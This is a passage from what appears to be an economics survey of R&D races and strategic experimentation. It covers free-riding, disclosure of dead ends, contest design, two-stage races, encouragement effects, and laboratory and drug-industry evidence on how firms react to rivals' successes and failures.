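The loss hardly depends on the size of the safe prize. Even if the safe line is worth just one dollar more than it costs, a firm strictly prefers to keep its rival away from it, and the loss is 12 per cent. For the same reason, a small reward can be enough to make firms disclose dead ends. Akcigit and Liu propose that a firm receive a payment from its rival if it proves a dead end to a third party. When the safe line has a net return of $1 million, payments of $0.5 million to the slower firm and $0.2 million to the faster one would recover losses of $19.6 million. They don't present this as a practical scheme, since the right payments depend on the details of the model and firms must be able to prove their failures. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* finds that public disclosure reduced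 duplication after the US began publishing patent applications by default 18 months after filing, though patent applications reveal successes, not dead ends.

Firms may also hide successes if a success is only a step towards the final prize. In Song and Zhao (2016), *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, a firm that solves the first of two stages can publish the solution for a reward, but publishing lets its rival start on the second stage. A firm that succeeds early publishes, while one that succeeds later keeps quiet in the hope that its rival will soon give up. A firm that has not succeeded after long enough leaves. If the first stage is probably solvable and research is expensive, a single firm is more likely to complete both stages than two competing firms, because each competitor fears that the other is secretly ahead and so leaves early, after too little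 effort.

### Whether a contest should announce successes

In these races the firms decide what to reveal. In a contest, the organiser can decide for them, and Halac, Kartik and Liu ask what it should announce if it wants at least one success. Contestants cannot see each other's effort, as in Wu's version with hidden effort, and future payoffs are not discounted.

Suppose two contestants have the running example's values, λ = s = 1 and a starting belief of 1/2, and the prize is 4. In an open contest that gives the whole prize to the first to succeed, both stop at time 0.55, as the planner's pair did. If the project is good, the probability that one of them succeeds before then is 2/3.

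If the organiser instead announces nothing until the end and divides the prize equally among all who have succeeded, each contestant learns only from its own failures. After failing for 0.69 units of time, it believes the project is good with probability 1/3. If the project is good, there is an even chance that the rival has already succeeded, so a success now would bring either 4 or 2, an average of 3. The expected reward from a unit of effort is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which just covers its cost. Each contestant therefore works until it succeeds or reaches time 0.69, and if the project is good, at least one of them succeeds with probability 3/4.

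To gain from hiding successes or sharing the prize, the organiser must do both. If it hides successes but still gives everything to the first, a contestant that has not succeeded knows that it can win only if its rival has failed as well. Secrecy then doesn't keep the contestant more optimistic, and the contestant also has to worry that the prize has already gone. If the organiser shares the prize but announces successes, the only extra effort comes after somebody has succeeded, when the organiser no longer needs it.

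With two contestants and a prize w, secrecy and equal sharing produce more innovation than the open contest exactly when λw/2 exceeds s, meaning that a contestant who knew the project was good would want to work for half the prize. With more contestants, the best rule of this kind is to announce successes only once n contestants have succeeded, where n is the largest number for which λw/n is at least s. Contestants won't undermine the rule by announcing their own successes earlier, because the news would make the others work harder and leave a smaller share for each.

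A planner who takes the extra effort into account would prefer the open contest with a prize equal to the full value of the innovation, because that contest is efficient. Secrecy becomes useful when the organiser cannot afford such a prize. In the example, with the prize fixed at 4, the open contest leads to too little effort whenever the innovation is worth more than 4. Secrecy raises the chance of an innovation from 33 to 37.5 per cent. It also raises expected total effort from 0.88 to 1.19, partly because one contestant may go on working after the other has succeeded. The higher chance of an innovation justifies the extra effort only if the innovation is worth more than about 7.5.

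### An incumbent that knows more

Firms can also differ in what they know before the race begins. In Awaya and Krishna (2019), *Startups and Upstarts*, an established firm and a startup are equally able, and the first to succeed takes the prize. Each starts with a private signal about whether the innovation is feasible, and the established firm's signal is more accurate. Each firm pays a running cost while it is in the race and sees when the other leaves. A firm that leaves cannot return.

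Awaya and Krishna show that in one equilibrium the startup wins more often. An established firm with a bad signal never enters. A startup enters whatever its signal, because it learns the established firm's signal at once by seeing whether that firm enters. The established firm learns the startup's signal only much later, when the startup leaves or stays. If both signals are good, or only the established firm's is, the two firms race on equal terms. If only the startup's is good, the startup may race alone.

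Suppose that λ = r = 1, the running cost is 1 and the prize is worth 4, so a firm should stop when its belief that the innovation is feasible falls to 1/4. The innovation is feasible with probability 1/2, and the signals are right 80 per cent of the time for the established firm and 70 per cent for the startup. A bad signal lowers the established firm's belief to 0.2, so it stays out. If it instead paid the running cost until the startup revealed a good signal, 0.82 units of time would pass without a success and its belief would be 0.10, too low for it to continue. A startup with a good signal that sees the established firm stay out has a belief of 0.37 and works alone. Overall, the startup wins 21.3 per cent of the time and the established firm 18.3 per cent.

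If the startup's information is much worse than the established firm's, this is the only equilibrium outcome. When the two are nearly equally well informed, there is also an equilibrium in which they swap roles. The established firm is hurt by what its presence in the race reveals, but Awaya and Krishna find that it would do even worse with a less accurate signal or no signal at all.

A planner who knew both signals and maximised the firms' joint profit would keep both firms working until their shared belief reached 1/4. The equilibrium has the same total effort and the same overall chance of success. But when only the startup has a good signal, it does all the work and takes 0.56 units of time, while the planner's two firms would take 0.28. Private information therefore lowers the intensity of effort here, and the firms lose profit only because success comes later.

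## When one success does not end the race

In most of the races so far, the first breakthrough settled the agents' question. Often, though, a success leaves more to do, and each agent has to consider how a rival's success will change everyone's later work.

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory, found a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at 35 degrees above absolute zero, which physicists had thought impossible. The material had no practical use at that temperature, but it suggested that better ones existed. Dosis and Muthoo (2019) recount in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* that hundreds of scientists joined the search after another team presented a material that worked at about 90 degrees. Choi used the same episode to motivate a model of two-stage research.

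### A rival that gets ahead

In Choi's race, a firm must complete two stages to win the prize. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Information Asymmetry* (Sarıkaya 2011) describes a first stage that may be impossible and a second that firms know how fast they can expect to complete. When a rival finishes the first stage, that is bad news for the firm behind because the rival is now closer to the prize. But the rival's success also proves that the first stage is possible, and Choi sums up the laggard's thought as "If you can do that, why not me?" In earlier two-stage models, nobody doubted that the stages were possible, so a rival's success was only bad news. Song and Zhao note that competition in those models is most intense when the firms are close to each other.

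Either effect can be stronger, as a small example shows. Two firms have λ = r = s = 1, so each can earn a safe income of 1 instead of working. The first stage may be impossible, but the second is always possible, and a firm working full time completes any possible stage at rate 1. The first firm to finish both stages wins a prize of 10, and the other gets nothing. All values below are gains over taking the safe income forever.

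We work backwards. If both firms have reached the second stage, each wins the prize of 10 at rate 1, pays 1 per unit of time, and loses the race to its rival at rate 1. With a discount rate of 1, each firm's value is (10 − 1)/3 = 3. A laggard still in the first stage gains that value of 3 if it catches up, so its own value is (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. The leader either wins the prize or is left with a value of 3 when the laggard catches up, so its value is (10 − 1 + 3)/3 = 4.

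The rival's success leaves the laggard with a value of 0.67, which can be more or less than it had before. If both firms believed that the first stage was possible with probability 0.9, each had a value of 1.01 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium, so the rival's success lowers the laggard's value. At a belief of 1/2, each had only 0.28, so the rival's success more than doubles the laggard's value. At a belief of about 0.72, the laggard's value does not change.

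With a smaller prize, the laggard always gives up, even though its rival's success has just shown that the first stage is possible. If the prize is 3.5, a firm in the second stage is worth 0.83 when its rival is there too. Trying to catch up costs the laggard 1 per unit of time, but success arrives at rate 1 and is worth only 0.83, so it gives up. Fudenberg and colleagues found the same outcome in races where the follower cannot jump ahead.

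### Why a larger prize can shorten the search

The laggard's decision also determines how long both firms persist in the first stage. Wu's condition for efficient effort applies here if we treat completion of the first stage as the breakthrough. The winner then gains the leader's value, and the loser gains the laggard's. If the laggard gives up, it is left with the safe income, so losing is neutral and both firms work full time until their belief falls to the efficient cutoff. If the laggard stays in the race, it has gained from its rival's success, so both firms have a reason to free-ride in the first stage.

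| Prize | Laggard's response | Leader's value | Laggard's value | Belief at which firms stop | Belief at which a planner stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | gives up | 1.45 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4.1 | keeps going | 1.38 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 7 | keeps going | 2.67 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 10 | keeps going | 4.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The laggard stays in the race when the prize exceeds 4. Just above that level, it gains almost nothing by staying but reduces the leader's payoff considerably, because the leader must share the second stage. Leading is therefore worth less with a prize of 4.1 than with one of 3.9. If no success occurs, firms that start with a belief of 0.9 put in a total effort of 1.40 for the smaller prize and at most 1.22 for the larger.

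Dosis and Muthoo prove the general version in a model with separate rounds and no discounting. The firms stop at the same belief as a planner when the prize is below a threshold, but too early when it is above. Their stopping belief jumps up as the prize rises past the threshold, so a fall in the value of the product can prolong research.

Although the stopping belief is efficient in their model, the race as a whole is not. Without discounting, speed has no value, so a planner would have at most one firm working at a time, but in equilibrium two firms often work at once. When both firms are in the second stage, they always duplicate each other's work. In the example above, where firms discount, the planner wants both to work in the first stage. It would keep the laggard working after a rival's success only if the prize exceeded 7, so for prizes between 4 and 7 the firms work too little before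 the first success and too much after it.

The jump depends on a firm's freedom to return. Choi assumed a firm that leaves cannot return, but remarked that if it could, the race might become a waiting game in which each firm wants the other to go first. Dosis and Muthoo allow firms to return at any time, so a leader cannot assume that a rival that has left will stay out.

The same threshold affects what firms would choose to reveal. A firm that completes the first stage would prefer to announce it at once when the prize is small, to drive its rival out, but to hide it when the prize is large, because the news would lead its rival to resume work. Choi suggests that the laggard's mixed reaction may explain why some firms shelve innovations.

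### Good news that proves nothing

A success can also leave the original question open. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, change one assumption of Keller, Rady and Cripps's game: a bad project now pays off occasionally too. A good project has successes at rate λ₁ and a bad one at the lower rate λ₀, and the safe income lies between λ₀h and λ₁h. At belief p, the expected rate is

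λ(p) = pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ₀.

By Bayes' rule, a success raises the belief from p to

j(p) = λ₁p/λ(p),

which is less than 1. While nobody succeeds, the belief falls by K(λ₁ − λ₀)p(1 − p) per unit of time. The value function has the familiar form,

u(p) = s + Jb + max over k of k(b − c),

but now c = s − λ(p)h, and the benefit of a unit of work is

b = {λ(p)[u(j(p)) − u(p)] − (λ₁ − λ₀)p(1 − p)u′(p)}/r.

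The term u(j(p)) − u(p) is the jump in value after a success. When λ₀ = 0, a success raises the belief to 1 and the value to g, whatever the other agents do. Here λ₀ > 0, so the agents are still learning after a success, and the value after the jump depends on what the others do. This dependence is the source of the encouragement effect, which Bolton and Harris discovered in the symmetric equilibrium of their game with noisy payoffs.

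Suppose that in the running example a bad project succeeds a fifth as often as a good one, so λ₁ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.2. A lone agent stops when its belief that the project is good falls to 0.2635. At that point, work costs 0.178 per unit of time, success arrives at rate 0.41, and one success would raise the belief to 0.64. The agent's value would then be 1.434, which is 0.434 more than the safe income. The expected gain from working is therefore 0.41 × 0.434 = 0.178 per unit of time, which just covers the cost.

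If a second agent joins and both plan to stop at 0.2635, a success would return both to full effort, and each would then learn about the project twice as fast as it could alone. That makes a belief of 0.64 worth more than 1.434 to each of them. The benefit of one more instant of work therefore exceeds 0.178, so each would do better to keep working than to stop. Keller and Rady prove that in every Markov perfect equilibrium at least one agent experiments below the lone agent's cutoff.

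This argument works only if an agent's success makes the others more likely to resume work and their work is useful to the agent that succeeded. The second condition fails when one success ends the race.

The effect does not remove free-riding. In the unique symmetric equilibrium, effort still keeps falling but never stops completely, as in the game with conclusive successes.

| Number of agents | Lone agent stops | Symmetric equilibrium stops | Planner stops |
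|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2635 | 0.2617 | 0.211 |
| 8 | 0.2635 | 0.2584 | 0.102 |

The equilibrium cutoff is lower with eight agents than with two, but the planner's cutoff falls much further. In both rows, encouragement closes only about 3 per cent of the gap between the lone agent's cutoff and the planner's.

Encouragement matters more for how agents divide the work. With conclusive successes, if agents swap roles only finitely many times, the last one to work is always worse off near the end than in the symmetric equilibrium. With inconclusive successes, Keller and Rady construct equilibria with finitely many swaps in which every agent does better than in the symmetric equilibrium. The agents keep experimenting at lower beliefs than in the symmetric equilibrium, and if they swap often enough, each agent's value is close to the average.

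Keller and Rady test numerically, with two agents, whether a group gains by rewarding whoever works last. They give the last experimenter a higher value after a success than its partner. The last experimenter then keeps experimenting at slightly more pessimistic beliefs, which raises the pair's average value at those beliefs. But the partner now has a lower value at optimistic beliefs and so begins to rest earlier, which lowers the pair's average value at optimistic beliefs. Keller and Rady suspect, but do not prove, that no single equilibrium is best for the group at every starting belief.

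### Improving a technology that everyone shares

In Keller and Rady's game, a success always makes further experiments more attractive. A success can make them less attractive when agents are improving something they already use. For example, an organisation that has found a better way to run its programmes gives up more when it takes staff off those programmes to look for further improvements.

In Curello's model, N agents share a technology of quality x. In the simplest version, an agent that devotes a fraction k of its effort to research earns (1 − k)x from using the technology. Full effort produces innovations at rate λ, and each innovation raises x for everyone by a random amount z with mean m. The agents know that progress is possible, so they have no belief to update, and x plays the role that p had in the earlier games. Everyone sees each innovation, but effort is hidden.

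With time measured so that r = 1, an agent's value is

v(x) = (1 − k)x + λK{E[v(x + z)] − v(x)},

where E denotes the average over the possible sizes z. The planner's problem is

v(x) = max over k of { (1 − k)x + λNk(E[v(x + z)] − v(x)) }.

At the quality where agents are about to stop working permanently, an innovation is worth m on average to each of them. The planner counts this gain for all N agents and keeps everybody at full effort until the cost x reaches λmN. An agent that counts only its own gain stops at λm. Curello proves that the game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, even when strategies may depend on the whole public history, and that effort in this equilibrium never exceeds the planner's level. Because effort is hidden, agents cannot use the punishments that restored full effort in the game of Hörner and colleagues.

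Greater patience does not remove the loss. If innovation sizes follow an exponential distribution, as agents become extremely patient, two of them get at most 82 per cent of the planner's value in any equilibrium, and five get at most 45 per cent.

In the range of partial effort, each agent is indifferent between research and use, so λ{E[v(x + z)] − v(x)} = x. Each unit of research by a partner is therefore worth x to the agent, and

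v(x) = x + (N − 1)kx.

Curello's solution for this range is v(x) = x + A(x)/λ, where A(x) is the area between x and λm under the curve that gives the expected number of innovations needed to raise the quality to λm.

### When a small improvement hurts everyone

With two agents, λ = 1/2 and exponentially distributed innovations with mean 2, research ends at a quality of 1 in equilibrium and at 2 under the planner. In equilibrium both agents work full time up to a quality of 0.68, after which their effort declines. The last two columns of the table describe a variant in which agents may discard innovations.

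| Quality | Each agent's effort | Value | Value under the planner | Effort with discarding | Value with discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 1.345 | 1.445 | 1 | 1.406 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 1.220 | 1.482 | 0.56 | 1.246 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 1.105 | 1.519 | 0.23 | 1.111 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.558 | 0 | 1.000 |

An innovation that raises the quality from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers each agent's value from 1.345 to 1.105, because each agent's partner now spends most of its time using the technology and very little improving it. A planner would keep effort at its maximum, so the same innovation would raise the value. Starting at 0.7, an innovation helps the agents only if it raises the quality above 1.345, and about 28 per cent of innovations do not.

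This result requires the cost of research to rise with the quality of the technology and innovations to vary in size. If all innovations were the same size, agents would work only when the next one was worth having. Harmful innovations are more likely in large teams, because each agent depends more on the others' research and loses more when they cut back. Curello suggests that harmful innovations may explain other researchers' observation that past successes can slow the arrival of new ideas in non-profit organisations.

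Curello then allows an agent to look at its innovation and secretly discard it before anyone adopts it. A planner would never want this, but in equilibrium an agent that finds a small improvement at a quality of 0.7 would rather discard it to keep its partner working. In the example, the agent discards about 30 per cent of its innovations, including one that would double the quality to 1.4.

Discarding benefits both agents, because they have the same value at every quality. Each also works harder, knowing that no small innovation will interrupt the search for a large one. At a quality of 0.7, discarding closes about three fifths of the gap to the planner's value. Curello proves that the option to discard never lowers payoffs in the symmetric equilibrium and raises them whenever some innovations would otherwise be harmful. If the team is large and innovation sizes vary enough, the agents do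 better with this option than in any equilibrium without it, including those in which they coordinate on different roles.

The conclusion also holds if agents hide innovations instead of destroying them, provided they cannot secretly develop what they have hidden. It depends on agents having no better remedy, such as a contract that rewards research. Discarding a useful technology is still wasteful, and agents gain from it only because they would otherwise stop looking.

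### When progress feeds exploration

Finding one improvement need not weaken the incentive to look for the next. In *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021), the payoff from research grows at the same rate as its cost, and each discovery extends the range of technologies from which agents can explore further.

Li arranges technologies along a line, with the status quo at zero. Quality follows a random path along the line, and agents know the path only as far as they have explored. An agent can spend effort on exploring further, which earns nothing immediately, or on using the best technology found so far. The payoff from using a technology is the exponential of its quality, so equal increases in quality raise the payoff by equal percentages.

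The state of the game is *a*, the gap between the quality of the best known technology and that of the newest one. When the gap is zero, any improvement sets a new record. A large gap means that recent results have been poor, and exploration may take a long time to match the best known quality, let alone exceed it.

Let u be an agent's value divided by the payoff from the best known technology. While the gap is positive,

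u(a) = 1 + Jβ + max over k of k(β − 1), where β = (σ²/2r)[u″(a) − θu′(a)].

σ measures how widely quality varies from one technology to the next, and θ is twice the path's average slope divided by σ². The 1 compared with β is the opportunity cost of a unit of exploration, since the agent gives up the best technology's payoff while exploring. A new record raises the benefit and the cost of exploration in the same proportion, so past success does not discourage research, unlike in Curello's model.

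When θ = −1 and σ²/2r = 2, a lone agent stops exploring at a gap of 1.52, where the newest technology yields 22 per cent as much as the best one. In the symmetric equilibrium, two agents reduce their effort as the gap widens and stop at 1.91, where the figure is 15 per cent. A planner would have both explore at full effort up to 2.49, where it is 8 per cent. Encouragement therefore moves the stopping point about 40 per cent of the way from the lone agent's to the planner's, though the gap is not directly comparable with the beliefs in Keller and Rady's game.

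Encouragement is stronger than in games with a fixed project because agents who explore further also find better technologies in the long run. Better prospects make exploration more valuable, so agents persist after worse results, which improves the prospects again. This feedback is absent from games with a fixed project, where even perfect knowledge is worth only a limited amount. In the symmetric equilibrium of Bolton and Harris, for example, each agent's effort below the myopic cutoff falls towards zero as the group grows.

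Whether the loop overcomes free-riding in a large team depends on θ and how patient the agents are. If θ is above −1, the average payoff of a technology rises with its distance from the status quo, and a planner's value per agent grows without limit as the team approaches a certain finite size. Li finds that if agents are also patient enough, the range of gaps at which they all explore full time in the symmetric equilibrium also grows without limit as the team approaches that size. With σ² = 2 and θ = −0.99, for example, this requires a discount rate below about 0.27.

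If either condition fails, a large enough team never explores at full effort. Adding members then changes neither the stopping gap nor anyone's payoff, but it divides the same benefit among more free-riders and reduces total exploration.

Even in the favourable case, agents explore more slowly than the planner would want. Every Markov perfect equilibrium of Li's game is inefficient, although no agent free-rides all the time. If one did, then once the others stopped, it could explore alone and, with a little luck, narrow the gap enough to bring them back. This prospect makes exploring worthwhile at the gap where the others give up, so every agent explores at some point.

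The strength of the feedback also depends on the assumption that payoffs grow exponentially with quality. Li cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a case that fits this assumption, and acknowledges that other technologies do not. If payoffs grew more slowly, Li suspects that encouragement could no longer overcome free-riding.

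## Evidence from laboratory races and from industry

The agents in these models revise their beliefs at every instant and know what their rivals would do at beliefs nobody has reached yet. Laboratory experiments can show how closely real people match this behavior. Experimenters set the odds and the payoffs, so they can calculate the equilibrium and efficient levels of effort. In industry, researchers see which projects firms start and stop, but they rarely know what the firms believed or how much effort would have been efficient.

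### The free-riding game with real players

Hoelzemann and Klein had 100 students in Sydney play the game of Keller and colleagues in groups of two or three. At any moment a player could earn a safe 10 points per second or work on a project that was good with probability 1/2. A good project paid 2,500 points about once in every 100 seconds of work. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average, and this risk of ending replaced discounting.

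In half of the groups, all members had the same project, so each player's results were informative for everyone. In the other half, each member's project was good or bad independently, so a partner's results gave no information about one's own project. All groups played the same six games with the same random outcomes, drawn in advance. Differences between the two kinds of group therefore come from the opportunity to learn from others.

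With these numbers, a lone player should stop at a belief of 0.233. A planner would stop at 0.164 with two players and 0.127 with three. The article gives 0.103 and 0.054, but its own formula and expected payoffs imply the higher figures. At beliefs between 0.233 and about 0.35, labeled the free-riding range in the table, at least one player rests in every Markov equilibrium, although the planner would have everyone work. Above roughly 0.37, a player should work whatever the others do.

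| | Two players, shared project | Two players, separate projects | Three players, shared project | Three players, separate projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time each player works, high beliefs | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Share of time each player works, free-riding range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Players who followed a cutoff rule | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one player at work | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
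| Switches per player and game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Average payoff in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

Players with a shared project worked much less in the free-riding range, as the theory predicts when rivals do too little. But they also worked less at high beliefs, where even a free-rider gains nothing by resting. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that the players meant to free-ride but misjudged when to start. In support of this, effort in groups of two fell significantly more from high beliefs to the free-riding range when the project was shared. The difference was not significant in groups of three.

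The players also seem to have taken turns. Exactly one of two players was at work 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 48 per cent if each had worked independently at the groups' average rate of 59 per cent. Hoelzemann and Klein had expected players to settle on the best equilibrium with memory, in which all players work until 0.233 and then stop together. This is simpler to carry out than taking turns, but the players did not settle on it. The experiment could not test the gradual slowdown of the symmetric Markov equilibrium, because players could only work fully or not at all.

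The other shortfall the theory predicts, early stopping, did not appear. In the two games that lasted long enough to show it, players with a shared project still worked between a third and a half of the time at beliefs below 0.233, where equilibrium effort is zero. Players with separate projects worked between 66 and 76 per cent of the time at those beliefs. The beliefs are calculated by Bayes' rule and players never saw them, so some players may have been too optimistic.

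Payoffs cannot show which equilibrium the players were closest to, or whether they earned less than they would have under the planner, because the predicted differences are too small. For two players, the expected payoff is 1,621 points without a partner, 1,688 to 1,691 in the Markov equilibria with turn-taking, 1,699 in the best equilibrium with memory and 1,715 under the planner. Free-riding therefore lowers the expected payoff by only about 1.5 per cent relative to the planner, far less than luck can raise or lower actual payoffs over six games. Players earned more with a shared project than with separate ones, and eye-tracking showed that they looked at their partners' results more often, so they evidently used the information.

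Effort can also fall short for reasons unrelated to rivals. Hoelzemann and Klein report that in an experiment by Hudja and Woods (2020), people who played the lone agent's version of the game tended to explore less than they should have. Without the groups that had separate projects, researchers could easily have mistaken such under-exploration for free-riding.

### Racing for a prize that certainly exists

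Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, study the opposite motive in a race without uncertainty. Their 94 subjects in Montreal ran 470 races in pairs. The first to collect 16 knowledge points won a prize of 20. In each round a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8, and each player received an extra point if both invested.

In equilibrium, players who are level invest as much as they can to get ahead. If one is at least two points ahead, the follower gives up and the leader proceeds at the low-cost rate, so the pair wastes nothing. The table shows the share of the best possible joint payoff that pairs lost. The player who was behind or level started 16 points from the finish in long races and 8 points in short races.

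| Starting position | Long race, predicted loss | Long race, actual loss | Short race, predicted loss | Short race, actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 38% | 27% | 17% | 14% |
| One player 2 points ahead | 0 | 20% | 0 | 10% |
| One player 4 points ahead | 0 | 14% | 0 | 6% |

Races between equals were the most wasteful, as predicted, but their losses were smaller than predicted, probably because one player often moved ahead and competition then eased. The unpredicted losses came from followers who would not give up. Players two points behind still chose the highest effort 61 per cent of the time. This waste resembles that in the races economists studied first, where the prize was certain. The finding is firmer than most because Kassab and Xie could calculate the efficient outcome exactly.

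The experiment is less informative about races in which the innovation may be impossible. Investment always produces points, so players don't grow more pessimistic or learn anything about their own chances from a rival's setbacks. The experiment also doesn't vary the loser's payoff, which in Wu's theory determines whether rivals work too much.

### Contests in which success may be impossible

Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, add uncertainty about whether success is possible. They test the theory of Halac, Kartik and Liu, in which an organiser can get more effort from contestants by keeping results secret and sharing the prize. Their 56 subjects in Alaska could draw a chip from a bag up to twice, at a cost of $6 per draw. The bag contained winning chips with probability 0.8, in which case each draw succeeded with a probability λ that the subjects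 knew. The prize was $40, and each subject had one rival who drew from the same bag.

The interesting choice is whether to draw again after a failure. The table gives the expected reward from a second draw, to compare with its $6 cost. It also shows how much more often subjects drew again than in the contest with public results, where the player knows that both have failed.

| Contest | Reward from a second draw, λ = 1/4 | Extra second draws | Reward from a second draw, λ = 3/4 | Extra second draws |
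|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public results, winner takes all | $6.06 | – | $3.75 | – |
| Secret results, winner takes all | $4.92 | 0 points | $2.34 | 43 points |
| Secret results, shared prize | $5.86 | 4 points | $7.97 | 60 points |

At λ = 3/4, two public failures are strong evidence that the bag is empty, and they discouraged subjects as the theory predicts. Subjects who did not know their rival's result kept drawing. Sharing the prize also encouraged drawing, but much less than secrecy did.

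Secrecy encouraged subjects even when the winner took everything, although in theory they should then give up because a rival may already have won. A subject who overlooked that possibility would value the second draw at about $9.40, which would explain the mistake. In theory, the public contest does better at λ = 1/4, but the difference in expected reward is only 20 cents, and it would be surprising if subjects had noticed it.

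This is good evidence that hidden failures prolong effort, but the extra effort need not be efficient. Suppose every subject whose failure is hidden at λ = 3/4 draws again. The second draws cost $4.80 on average and raise the chance that at least one subject succeeds from 75 to 79.7 per cent. They are efficient only if the innovation is worth more than about $102, two and a half times the prize.

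Subjects also entered contests they should have avoided. At λ = 0.05, a first draw was worth less than $2, yet two thirds of subjects gave up $6 for it. The answer sheet may be part of the reason, since subjects were entered in every contest they did not cross out.

### Learning that a rival is ahead

In the contests with chips, a success ended the uncertainty and sometimes the race. Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare's *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests* uses two stages instead, so that players can learn from a rival's partial success, as in Choi's model, both that the first stage is possible and that the rival is closer to the prize.

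They had 360 students compete in 528 races. Each stage was a puzzle in which the player had to fit items worth a given total into a bag with a weight limit. Such puzzles are hard enough that a player who finds no answer cannot tell whether one exists. The first stage had no solution with probability 0, 20 or 40 per cent, depending on the race, and the players knew this probability. The second stage always had a solution. The winner earned $5. A player could leave at any time for an easier puzzle that paid $1.

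Among players whose first stage did have a solution, a 40 per cent chance that it had none raised the share who quit by 20 percentage points, compared with players who knew that a solution existed. The share of races in which anybody completed the first stage fell by 23 points. A planner would also abandon some good projects, so these figures do not show that players quit too soon.

Mostagir and colleagues then compared players who saw a rival's progress immediately with players who saw nothing until the race was over. With a 40 per cent risk of an impossible stage, both players reached the second stage 28 percentage points less often when they could see each other's progress. This is the opposite of the theoretical prediction that news of a rival's success should keep the follower going in doubtful races. Even with no such risk, immediate news raised quitting by 17 percentage points, and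 nearly all of those who quit were behind.

One reason may be that the players were not equally skilled. Mostagir and colleagues grouped them by skill, but a player who saw a rival solve the puzzle first could still conclude that the rival was better at puzzles. Because firms in Choi's model are equally able, they cannot draw that conclusion. The experiment is therefore a weak test of encouragement between equals, but it may describe real races fairly well, because firms are seldom sure how good their rivals are.

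In the doubtful races, somebody completed the first stage 12 percentage points more often when players could see each other's progress, though this difference is only marginally significant. This was also unexpected, because in theory two players who can see that neither has advanced should become pessimistic faster than two who know only their own failures. Mostagir and colleagues suggest that players were reluctant to leave while they could see that the rival was still trying. In Deck and Kimbrough's experiment, by contrast, subjects gave up after seeing a rival's failure. Those subjects saw a definite failure from a known number of attempts, whereas a puzzle-solver saw only that the rival had not finished yet.

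The most successful rule was to announce the players' positions once, at a time fixed in advance. Compared with no news, it reduced quitting in the most doubtful races by 18 points and raised the chance that somebody completed the first stage by 15. Players had a reason to wait for the announcement, and some solved the puzzle in the meantime. These estimates come from only 106 races, and the benefit came from the two earliest of the four possible announcement times.

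A public leaderboard may lead to fewer attempts and a worse winning result even in contests with a fixed end date in which players pay for each attempt and the best result wins. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) show this in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, and their laboratory results largely agree.

### How drug developers react to rivals' failures

Drug development is one of the few industries in which outsiders can observe firms learning from one another. Firms register their clinical trials publicly, and most announce when they abandon a drug. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger 2021) follows clinical projects from 1997 to 2014 and concentrates on phase II, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Only about a third of the drugs in phase II reach phase III, and about one in six reaches approval.

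Firms formally ended about 30 per cent of the phase II projects in the sample. Krieger compared the rate at which firms ended projects after a rival had abandoned one with the rate when there was no such news, adjusting for how long projects normally last. Firms' reactions depended on how closely the two projects were related.

| Project the rival abandoned | Effect on the rate at which a firm ends its own project |
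|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | More than doubles |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Rises by 18% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No change on average |

A rival's exit makes the mechanism look less promising and means the market will have one fewer competitor. The last row isolates the news about competition, which made firms more likely to continue only when there were few competitors to begin with. The first row combines both kinds of news, and there the bad news about the mechanism clearly matters more.

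In the lag model of Klein and colleagues, by contrast, a rival's failure makes investors more willing to invest. The difference probably arises because only the first success earns a prize in that model, whereas several drugs for the same disease can all earn money, so a drug developer gains less when a rival drops out.

News of a failure can spread quickly among rivals. In 2018, for example, Incyte announced the failure of epacodastat, a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

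Several of Krieger's findings suggest that firms quit because of what they learn from rivals' failures. Firms react most to the failures that are most informative about their own projects. Those with projects in the last stage of trials react less, as they should, since they have more evidence of their own. Drugs with the same mechanism could also fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, without any firm learning from another. Krieger tested this explanation in several ways and concludes that it does not account for the results.

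Krieger estimates that without learning from rivals, firms would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 quarter-years in total, or 3.7 per cent more, and that this learning redirected more than $2 billion of research money. This was a saving only if the abandoned drugs would have failed, which is unknown because the trials that could have tested them never took place. Even if one of the drugs were later proved to work, its developer would not necessarily have been wrong to abandon it, since the best plan also abandons some good projects.

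Krieger's results confirm that a rival's failure reduces effort, as in almost every model of these races. They don't show whether the resulting effort is too low, because firms would respond to bad news whether they stopped at the planner's cutoff or too early. The study also can't detect firms that wait for others to go first, because it starts with projects already in trials. Krieger considers such waiting unlikely, since trials take years and a firm with a patent can't spare the time.

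Some evidence suggests that firms undervalue the most informative research. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, link drug candidates to later, molecularly similar drugs. They find that novel candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful successors. This information externality supports the case that rivals do too little research, at least on novel drugs. But a successor may also take sales from existing drugs, so the size of the spillover alone does not determine how much research would be efficient.

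### Do stronger patents lead to more innovation?

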